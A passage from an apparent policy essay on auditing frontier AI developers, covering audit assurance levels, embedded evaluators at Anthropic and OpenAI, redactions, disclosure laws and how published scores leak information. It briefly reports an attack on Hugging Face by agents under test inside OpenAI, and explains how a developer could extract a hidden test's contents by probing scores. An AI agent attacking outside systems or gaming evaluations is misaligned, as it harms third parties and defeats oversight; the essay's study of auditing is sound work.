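| AAL-2 | Months; samples of training and test logs; compute records; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Anything outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
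| AAL-3 | Years; the weights, the training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

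At AAL-1, an auditor could test the developer's model with its own hazard prompts but would rely on the developer's word that customers use the same version. At AAL-2, it would rerun some of the 500 prompts and compare the tested model's statistical signature with the public model's. It could then tell whether the 2% figure applied to the model in use and was computed correctly, as long as any errors were careless rather than deliberate. The auditor would need AAL-3 or AAL-4 to catch a developer determined to cheat.

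The levels also widen the audit from one model to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but misjudges the overall risk. A developer might have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier internal model that is allowed to use far more tools. An accurate report on the chatbot alone would give false reassurance about the company as a whole.

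The paper recommends AAL-1 for all leading systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. That looks optimistic, because the higher levels depend on tools such as proofs of training and trustworthy hardware, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need until about 2029 to produce even a proof of concept for the largest training runs. Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper. These organisations would probably do much of the auditing, so they have a professional interest in more of it, though the independence rules the paper proposes would bind them too.

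### Why evaluators need secrecy too

Confidentiality agreements mostly protect the developer. In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need protection too. They use the term "mutual privacy" for keeping both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's questions confidential. They think current arrangements for outside testing don't achieve this and protect the evaluator especially poorly.

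If auditors test a model through the developer's API, the developer can see their questions. Giving auditors the weights avoids this but exposes the model. Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and secure hardware to avoid both problems, and AVERI attempted this in its enclave test of Gemini.

Placing evaluators inside a company helps protect the developer's confidential information but may make it harder to keep the evaluators' tests private. Evaluators who work on a company laptop can read internal documents without taking copies home, but any private tests they run there are on a machine the company controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for secure environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. Without them, embedded evaluators should probably assume that their test questions can't be reused after one engagement.

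### What became of the September pledges

Days after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give evaluators access, more than 100 researchers and evaluators signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, protection against retaliation, full editorial control, and no other significant business with the company. The letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

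On 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of the AI evaluator METR company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

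UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic, with only METR on the top tier. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

Another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on this contract, but it has reason to keep a business partner happy, and the arrangement does not meet the open letter's conditions.

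OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's and Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
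|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly that of an internal risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts |
| What the developer may keep out of the report | Listed categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
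| What the evaluator may say about the gaps | What kind of material is missing and whether the removal was justified | How the gaps affect its conclusions | Whether the gaps affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that the 2% was the best of three test runs. If Apollo finds the other two runs in the logs, it can report them. If it can't access the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the remark, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions.

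Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back an "overpromise". OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

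The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more to the public than the missing Slack access. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents being tested inside OpenAI, and a company's newest models run internally before anyone else can use them. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

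Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, but he considers all four assessors good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to appoint them.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's work at Anthropic before the embedding arrangement shows how much redaction can matter. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against the company, and found the redactions justified on balance and correctly marked. METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it wrote that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff who used the models had too few respondents and imprecise questions (METR, 2026). That section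 also relied heavily on non-public tests and monitoring, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

In November METR published two further reviews. For the first, it spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviews to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

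Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster and worsen the risk that worried METR.

McCandlish has a strong point, because a working method for faster AI research is worth more to a copier than any test score and could do real harm if it spread. But Anthropic also profits from keeping the method secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival and how much would only have embarrassed the company. METR reduced the problem by listing the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted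 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it worse that other experts can't examine it.

The second review compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

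METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A cryptographic proof that the central estimate was below two would have been valid but would have hidden how close the estimate was to two. METR found the gap because it could read both versions.

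METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models. McCandlish said the research-speed assessment began before the September pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that assessment, but under the October terms each redaction would have to fall into one of the agreed categories.

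### What the law makes public

Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time, so legislators have begun to require some disclosures. The main laws divide information much as audits do, with a fuller account for the authorities and a shorter one for the public.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training and testing, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The authorities must protect any trade secrets in what they receive. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which mainly serves copyright holders. The Commission's template for this summary requires little detail. For text, a developer reports the size of its training data in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A rival would learn almost nothing from that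 range, but it would learn more from the list of websites, which covers the top 10% of the web domains from which the developer collected data, ranked by amount of content.

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of models that pose systemic risk can meet the Act's safety duties. Before releasing each such model, signatories send the AI Office a report with their risk assessment and test results. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The 2% figure could therefore appear in a report to the AI Office without the public seeing it.

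California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, emphasizes publication more. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, its results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company go to a state emergency agency, as do reports of serious incidents, which are normally due within 15 days.

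A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training recipe easily meets this definition, but the rate at which a model gives dangerous answers hardly does, because a competitor would mainly use that figure in advertising.

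SB 53 requires no routine check on whether redactions are justified and no independent audit. One simple improvement would be for the developer to add a random number to the unredacted report, hash the result, and print the hash in the public version. If the state later demanded the full report, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the text.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the EU code as fully covering misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but the two state laws as fully covering only information security. Neither state law covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

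Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits, starting in 2028. Their value to the public will depend on how much of the auditor's report is published. If a company had to publish only a statement that an audit took place, readers would learn less than they do from METR's heavily redacted reports.

Someone also has to decide who counts as an auditor, and two Californian bills from 2025 proposed different ways to do so. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm. That would reward companies for submitting to scrutiny, but it might also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help readers judge whether a published verdict came from a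 competent source.

### Burdens, compelled speech and trade secrets

The venture capital firm a16z opposes many of these duties. Writing for the firm in *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that many proposed mandates give users little benefit and threaten start-ups with "unconstitutional compliance burdens". He objects to duties to disclose model design, training data, safety tests and predictions about speculative harms. a16z instead proposes a short list of "model facts". The argument deserves an answer on its merits, though the firm has a financial interest because AI start-ups it invests in would pay the compliance costs.

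Concern about the cost to small firms is justified. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would take 15% to 30% of the revenue of a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue, but about 0.1% for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. A revenue threshold like SB 53's therefore answers most of the objection. The EU requires a training-data summary even from small developers, though in a lighter form. Start-ups also have a fair complaint about differing state rules, because a company that outgrows the thresholds may need two procedures for reporting one incident, with a deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

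American court rulings on compelled speech favour duties to disclose measured results. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the duty was reasonable and not too burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought this forced them to take positions on contested questions. A duty to publish the number of dangerous answers a model gives to a stated set of prompts looks much closer to the duty in *Zauderer*. A duty to predict the chance of a catastrophe is easier to challenge, though courts have not yet settled whether they would uphold either.

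Trade secrets are the strongest reason for keeping disclosures short. A list of facts about a model would give a copier little to work with, but a verifier would also need the test protocol to have much to check. The existing laws let developers redact trade secrets, so the remaining dispute is mostly about who reviews the redactions. A regulator or an auditor could do this by reading both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's reports. Showing its secrets to one more reader would harm the developer far less than publishing them.

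## How much information a published summary can carry

Reviewers of a developer's redactions must judge how much each missing figure would have revealed. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, sets an upper limit that depends only on how many different values the developer could have published. For a single score, this limit is tiny compared with the size of a model's weights, but the score could still reveal a secret design choice.

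### The basic limit

Let $W$ be the weights, $S$ the published summary, and $K$ everything the reader already knows, such as the test questions and the developer's earlier papers. If $S$ can take $N$ different values, then

$$I(W;S\mid K)\;\le\;H(S\mid K)\;\le\;\log_2 N$$

$H(S\mid K)$ is the summary's entropy, which measures how uncertain the reader is about the summary before seeing it. $I(W;S\mid K)$ is the mutual information, the average amount by which the summary reduces the reader's uncertainty about the weights. Both are measured in bits. A reader learns one bit from a yes/no answer if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

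The first inequality follows from the definition of mutual information:

$$I(W;S\mid K) = H(S\mid K) - H(S\mid W,K)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the summary that would remain for someone who also knew the weights. It can't be negative, so the information a reader gains about the weights is at most their uncertainty about the summary before reading it. The second inequality holds because uncertainty is greatest when all $N$ values are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 N$. For example, three yes/no questions are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely values, and $\log_2 8 = 3$.

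The limit applies regardless of the reader's prior knowledge or computing power. It is a limit on the average, so one surprising result can reveal more. Suppose readers are 95% sure that a model's dangerous-answer rate is below 3%. A "yes" gives them 0.07 bits, and a "no" gives them 4.3 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.29 bits, well under the limit of 1 bit.

$N$ has to count everything the developer could have varied. If the developer may stay silent, silence counts as one more value. If it can publish on any of 30 days, the date can carry up to 4.9 bits. The limit covers only the summary, so it gives no protection if the accompanying proof leaks the weights.

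### From one score to full answers

A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 1001 \approx 10$ bits. Two hundred such scores carry at most about 2,000 bits. A model with 400 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, about 800 million times as much.

The limit rises quickly as the developer publishes more detail. A pass or fail mark for each question allows up to 1,000 bits per test. If the developer publishes the answers themselves, at 500 tokens each, every token is a choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, or about 17.2 bits. The limit for the test is then

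$$1000 \times 500 \times 17.2 \approx 8.6 \text{ million bits}$$

| Published after a test of 1,000 questions | Most it can carry | Tests needed to reach 1.6 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score passes a threshold | 1 bit | 1.6 trillion |
| The score | About 10 bits | About 160 billion |
| A pass or fail mark for each question | 1,000 bits | 1.6 billion |
| Full answers of 500 tokens | About 8.6 million bits | About 186,000 |

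The last row overstates how much information the answers contain, because most words in a text are easy to predict from the words before them. But someone could copy much of what the model does without recovering all of its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). So although the table shows that scores can't reveal a large model's weights, 185,000 sets of answers might still be unsafe to publish.

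### Why recipes are less safe than weights

The same limit applies to any secret, including the training recipe. If a developer has chosen one of eight possible designs, and a rival considers them equally likely, the secret is only 3 bits. A single score out of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits, more than three times as much.

A summary that can take $N$ possible values can multiply a reader's chance of guessing a secret by at most $N$. A rival's chance of guessing all 400 billion weights is so small that multiplying it by 1,001 makes no practical difference. But the rival's chance of guessing the design starts at one in eight, so the summary could raise it to certainty.

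How much a published score helps a rival guess a model's design depends on how closely the score follows the design. A score for recalling details from very long texts might point to one way of building the model's memory. A dangerous-answer rate probably reveals little about the design because it depends on many other things, especially the safety training. A rival can improve its guess by training a small model of each candidate design and checking which one produces a similar pattern of scores, so a long list of scores is riskier to publish than any single score on it.

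Duddu and Rao (2019), in *AIRAVATA*, measured leaks of this kind as a fall in entropy. They treated the number, size and type of a network's layers as separate unknowns that different attacks might reveal. No single attack uncovered everything, so an attacker gained most by combining several. They also noted that a rival who knows the exact architecture still has to train the copy and is unlikely to get an identical model.

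The number of bits in a secret doesn't measure its value. Suppose a rival is considering a training method that would cost $50 million to try and bring in $200 million if it worked. If the rival thinks the chance of success is 10%, the expected return is $20 million, and it won't try. If another developer's results then make clear that the method works, the rival has learned only one yes/no answer, but it can now expect a profit of $150 million. A thousand bits from the last digits of randomly chosen weights would be worthless to it.

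Something similar happened in a 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team called MindsAI had pioneered test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering. MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5% and chose not to release its code, but its work inspired many others to write their own versions. The competition's winners used the technique and scored 53.5%. They knew the general method as well as MindsAI's score, so the score alone doesn't account for their result. Still, the name of a technique and evidence that it worked were enough for others to nearly match an unreleased program.

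### Repeated questions

Information from several summaries adds up. For $k$ summaries, the limit is the sum of the separate limits:

$$I(W;S_1,\dots,S_k\mid K)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2 N_i$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, even if the reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But a reader who can adapt the questions can use those bits much more efficiently. Suppose a developer won't publish its score out of 1,000 but will prove whether the score is above or below any number a customer names. By asking about 500, then 250 or 750, and halving the range each time, the customer can find the exact score in ten questions. A developer that wants to reveal only one bit therefore has to fix the threshold in advance and refuse to answer for any other.

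### How scores leak the test

Scores can also reveal the contents of a private test to the developer, even if the test runs in an enclave and the developer never sees a question. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of 500 secret prompts. The developer then submits the same model, changed only to give a dangerous answer whenever the prompt contains the word "poison". If the rate rises to 3.4%, seven more prompts drew dangerous answers, so at least seven contain that word. With thousands of versions, the developer could work out much of the test's vocabulary and train its next model accordingly.

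A test is a far smaller secret than a model, so a few thousand scores can matter. The ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 private puzzles from 2020 to 2024. Entries in 2024 ran on a machine with no internet access, so the score was supposed to be the only thing that came out. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores, each of which could extract a tiny amount of information about the hidden puzzles. (The number may be higher, since the 2024 competition alone had 17,789 entries.)

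At about 7 bits per score, 10,000 scores could carry 70,000 bits. Each puzzle's answer is a grid of at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible values per cell, so 100 answers contain at most about 300,000 bits. In principle, the scores could have revealed nearly a quarter of that. The actual leak was surely much smaller, because the scores were spread among many teams and most entries weren't designed to extract anything. Chollet and colleagues still describe a significant risk of overfitting, in which programs come to fit these 100 puzzles better than new ones of the same kind.

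Their remedy was to use one hidden set for the scores that participants see during a competition and another for the final result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two such sets of 120 puzzles each. Chollet and colleagues write that this eliminates the risk to the final set, but it does so only if the organisers report few final scores or replace the set regularly. ARC Prize also sends the interim set to commercial models through their APIs. To limit that exposure, it has agreements under which the companies keep no data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and hidden puzzles, because a narrowing gap can mean the hidden ones are leaking.

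### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how to publish many scores from the same test without making the scores unreliable. The paper examines Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels, such as "yes" or "no" for each of several thousand items, and Kaggle scores them against the true labels, which it keeps secret.

They first showed how to exploit such scores without any skill at the task:

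1. Submit many lists of random guesses. Each will be right about half the time.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than half.
3. For each item, choose the label that most of the remaining lists chose.

Each list that survives the second step matches the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The false gain grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden labels, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Blum and Hardt tried this with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final list scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000, as expected from random guesses.

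Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which did nothing to stop this. Even much coarser rounding, to steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ items, only halves the number of bits in a score, for example from 10 to 5 for 1,000 items. Blum and Hardt therefore concentrated on how often participants receive a new score.

Their method, the Ladder, releases a score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin $\eta$, and it rounds the score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since the best score can improve by that margin only about $1/\eta$ times, the results of $t$ submissions carry at most

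$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}$$

bits in total. With a margin of 5 percentage points and 10,000 submissions, $B$ is about 430. If the organiser simply rounded every score to 5 points, the limit would be about 44,000.

The Ladder also worked well with honest participants. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. The protection is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator would therefore have to count a developer and its subsidiaries and contractors as one participant.

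The Ladder has a serious flaw for public safety figures because it shows only the best score so far. If a developer released a model with a dangerous-answer rate of 10%, the Ladder would keep displaying the 2% of an earlier, safer model. An evaluator could change the rule to publish any large change in either direction, but the count of bits would no longer hold. That count depends on the published score only improving, and a dangerous-answer rate can rise and fall any number of times. The original Ladder is better suited to private feedback while a developer is still improving a model. The official result should come from a separate set of questions.

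### Publishing less

A developer can make a published figure less precise to reveal less confidential information, but outsiders then also learn less about safety. The table shows four ways to publish a 2% dangerous-answer rate measured on 1,000 prompts.

| Form | Most it can carry | How 2% appears | What a verifier can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 10 bits | 2.0% | Nothing is missing |
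| Rounded to 5 points | 4.4 bits | 0% | Any difference between rates below 2.5% |
| One of five ranges | 2.3 bits | 1% to 3% | Changes within the range |
| Threshold | 1 bit | Below 3% | How close the rate is to the threshold |

Rounding to the nearest 5 points works for a score that could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, but it is a poor choice for rare events. The true rate could rise from 0.1% to 2.4% and the published figure would still be a misleading 0%. Ranges with limits at 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10% carry about half as many bits but are much more useful for rare events, because they are narrow where small differences matter.

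Disclosing only that a result is below a threshold reveals the least and is easy to prove, but it gives developers a reason to aim just below the threshold. It also hides trends. If a developer's models had rates of 0.2%, 1% and 2.9% in successive years, all three would pass, and the public would have no warning if the next one failed. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research had the same weakness.

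Pooling categories also hides detail. With 1,200 prompts spread evenly over 12 hazards, separate scores carry up to 80 bits and a single overall score about 10. An overall rate of 2% means 24 dangerous answers, and all of them could concern one hazard, which would then have a rate of 24%. A developer could expose the worst cases by also publishing whether any category exceeded, say, 5%, which would add only one bit.

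### Adding noise

A tester can also add a small random number to a score before releasing it. The usual way to measure the resulting protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record makes little difference to what anyone sees. If $D$ and $D'$ are two versions of a test that differ in a single question, and $M$ is the procedure that produces the noisy score, the guarantee is that for any range of scores $R$

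$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no range of scores is more than 1.65 times as likely with one version of the test as with the other, so the score is weak evidence about any particular question.

The amount of noise depends on how much one question can change the score. On a test with 1,000 questions, one question can change it by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of $0.1/\varepsilon$ points. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that is 0.2 points, which is less than the score's sampling error, so a verifier loses very little from one noisy score.

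Privacy loss grows as more scores are published. By the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so keeping the total at 0.5 over 200 scores would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025 for each, and the average noise would be 40 points. Better accounting reduces the noise considerably, but not enough to measure a rate of 2%.

This guarantee protects single questions in a test, and a similar one can protect single documents in a training set. Neither can usefully hide the whole model. Two models might score 0% and 100%, so noise large enough to make any two models look alike would also hide which one was dangerous.

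Noise is also weak protection for a model's answers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) studied attackers who rebuild a model from its responses and found that adding independent noise to each response mainly forces them to ask more questions. In the simplest case, an attacker who wants a tenth of the error needs about ten times as many questions, because the noise averages out. Wang and colleagues recommend noise that depends on the questions asked and is correlated across answers. For a published score, the simplest precaution is to draw the noise once and give everyone the same noisy figure.

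Whoever draws the noise can cheat. A developer, for example, could keep redrawing it until a bad score looked good, or blame a bad result on it. To hide the test from the developer, the evaluator should draw the noise and keep it secret. To hide details of its own data, the developer could commit to a random number before the evaluator publishes another, then combine the two to produce the noise. The developer could then prove it had done this without revealing its number.

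### Delay

Delaying publication can make a summary less useful to a rival, though it doesn't reduce the number of bits disclosed. A developer could publish a commitment to a score on the day of the test and reveal the score six months later. The developer should fix the delay in advance, because otherwise the choice of date could reveal information.

Delayed publication works best for figures that reveal more about methods than about danger, such as the exact amount of computing power used or the speed of a company's research. It works badly for a dangerous-answer rate, because people would use the model for six months before they learned the rate, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. A developer could avoid most of this problem by publishing a range or a threshold result at once and the exact figure later.

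### A yes or no about a secret warhead

Arms control inspectors face a similar problem when they verify that a country is dismantling nuclear weapons. They need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on checks that would confirm only a few properties, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), point out that once the thresholds are set, the owner knows exactly which ways of cheating will pass. A developer that has to prove a rate below 3% knows this too.

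Checks of this kind rely on an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object and displays only a green or red light. The light reveals one bit, but the device holds all the secret data, so the inspectors might bug it. The owner might also rig it to show green. An enclave that releases only a pass or fail has the same weaknesses.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the secret data. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* compares the idea to a game in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 40. She secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which bag goes with which bucket, and Alice pours the marbles in. Bob then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He knew beforehand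 that the total would be 100, so he learns only that the bags match.

The warhead version uses a beam of neutrons instead of marbles:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a missile in service, so that both sides can be confident it is real.
2. The two sides agree on a total count for every detector, such as 1,000. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they contain no electronics to tamper with.
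3. The owner secretly preloads two matching sets of detectors. If 400 counts would come through the warhead at some position, the detector for that position starts with 600.
4. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference and which with the object being tested.
5. Both objects go in front of the beam. If they are the same, every detector ends up near 1,000.

Suppose the object is a fake that lets through 500 counts. The owner could preload one set with 500 to match it, but the inspector might use that set with the real warhead and get 900. In that case, the other set would show 1,100 with the fake. Chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32, so differences of 100 at many positions would be obvious. The owner avoids detection only if the inspector chooses the matching arrangement, which has a probability of one half. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's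 confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, and the exact figure for five is $1 - 0.5^5 = 96.9\%$.

The random variation in the total also reveals nothing about the object. The owner's preloads vary by chance in the same way as the measurement, so the total has the same spread as a count of 1,000 with no object in the beam. The inspector could therefore have produced such numbers without visiting the site.

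In simulations for *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. With about 60 to 65 detectors, the check missed fewer than 1% of these fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects, which the inspector would then retest.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method in a laboratory, using seven detectors, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The genuine arrangement produced a flat result, and three fakes stood out. A fourth fake, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was harder to distinguish. A genuine object would look at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so they suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests. The experiment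 used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material, so it is good evidence for the principle but not for a working inspection.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review that Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues wrote for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, identifies several problems with the proposal. The secret pattern stays hidden only if the objects match. If the inspected object is a fake or slightly misaligned, the result is no longer flat, and the inspector sees part of the pattern. If the beam never switched on, the detectors would show the entire preload. Small errors invisible in one measurement could also add up over many, much as repeated scores do. The check also proves only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference they could all be empty containers.

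AI developers have an easier task in some respects. Digital copies are exact, so a hash can identify the reference model without lining up the copies first. A zero-knowledge proof can also go beyond matching and show that a score is below a threshold, and a failed attempt needn't expose the weights. Developers still need a trusted reference, because a proof that the served model matches the tested one is useful only if someone has tested that model well.

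## What a rival can infer in practice

A score contains too little information to reveal a large model's weights, but a rival can learn useful things without them. Researchers testing what a rival could infer have worked out training settings from a graph, a model's approximate size from its knowledge of trivia, and part of a model's final layer from the probabilities it assigned to words. They mostly used material that developers release for other reasons, mainly through paid APIs. A developer deciding whether to publish its 2% figure therefore has to consider what the figure would add to what rivals can already find out.

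### Reading training settings from a graph

Developers often illustrate their results with plots. A loss plot shows how a model's error changes during training. A t-SNE plot is a scatter diagram in which each dot stands for one test item, and items that the model represents similarly lie close together. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, tested whether a screenshot of one such plot could reveal how someone had trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. For each of three sets of images, they took four steps:

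1. They trained 2,250 "shadow" models, choosing each one's design and training settings at random from a list of common options.
2. They drew the same kind of plot for every shadow model.
3. They trained another image classifier to look at a plot and name the settings behind it.
4. They tested this classifier on plots from 750 models it had not seen.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights during training, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each adjustment.

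| Secret | Options | Correct by guessing | Correct from a t-SNE plot | Correct from a loss plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Optimiser | 2 | 50% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Batch size | 4 | 25% | 60.5% | 91.4% |

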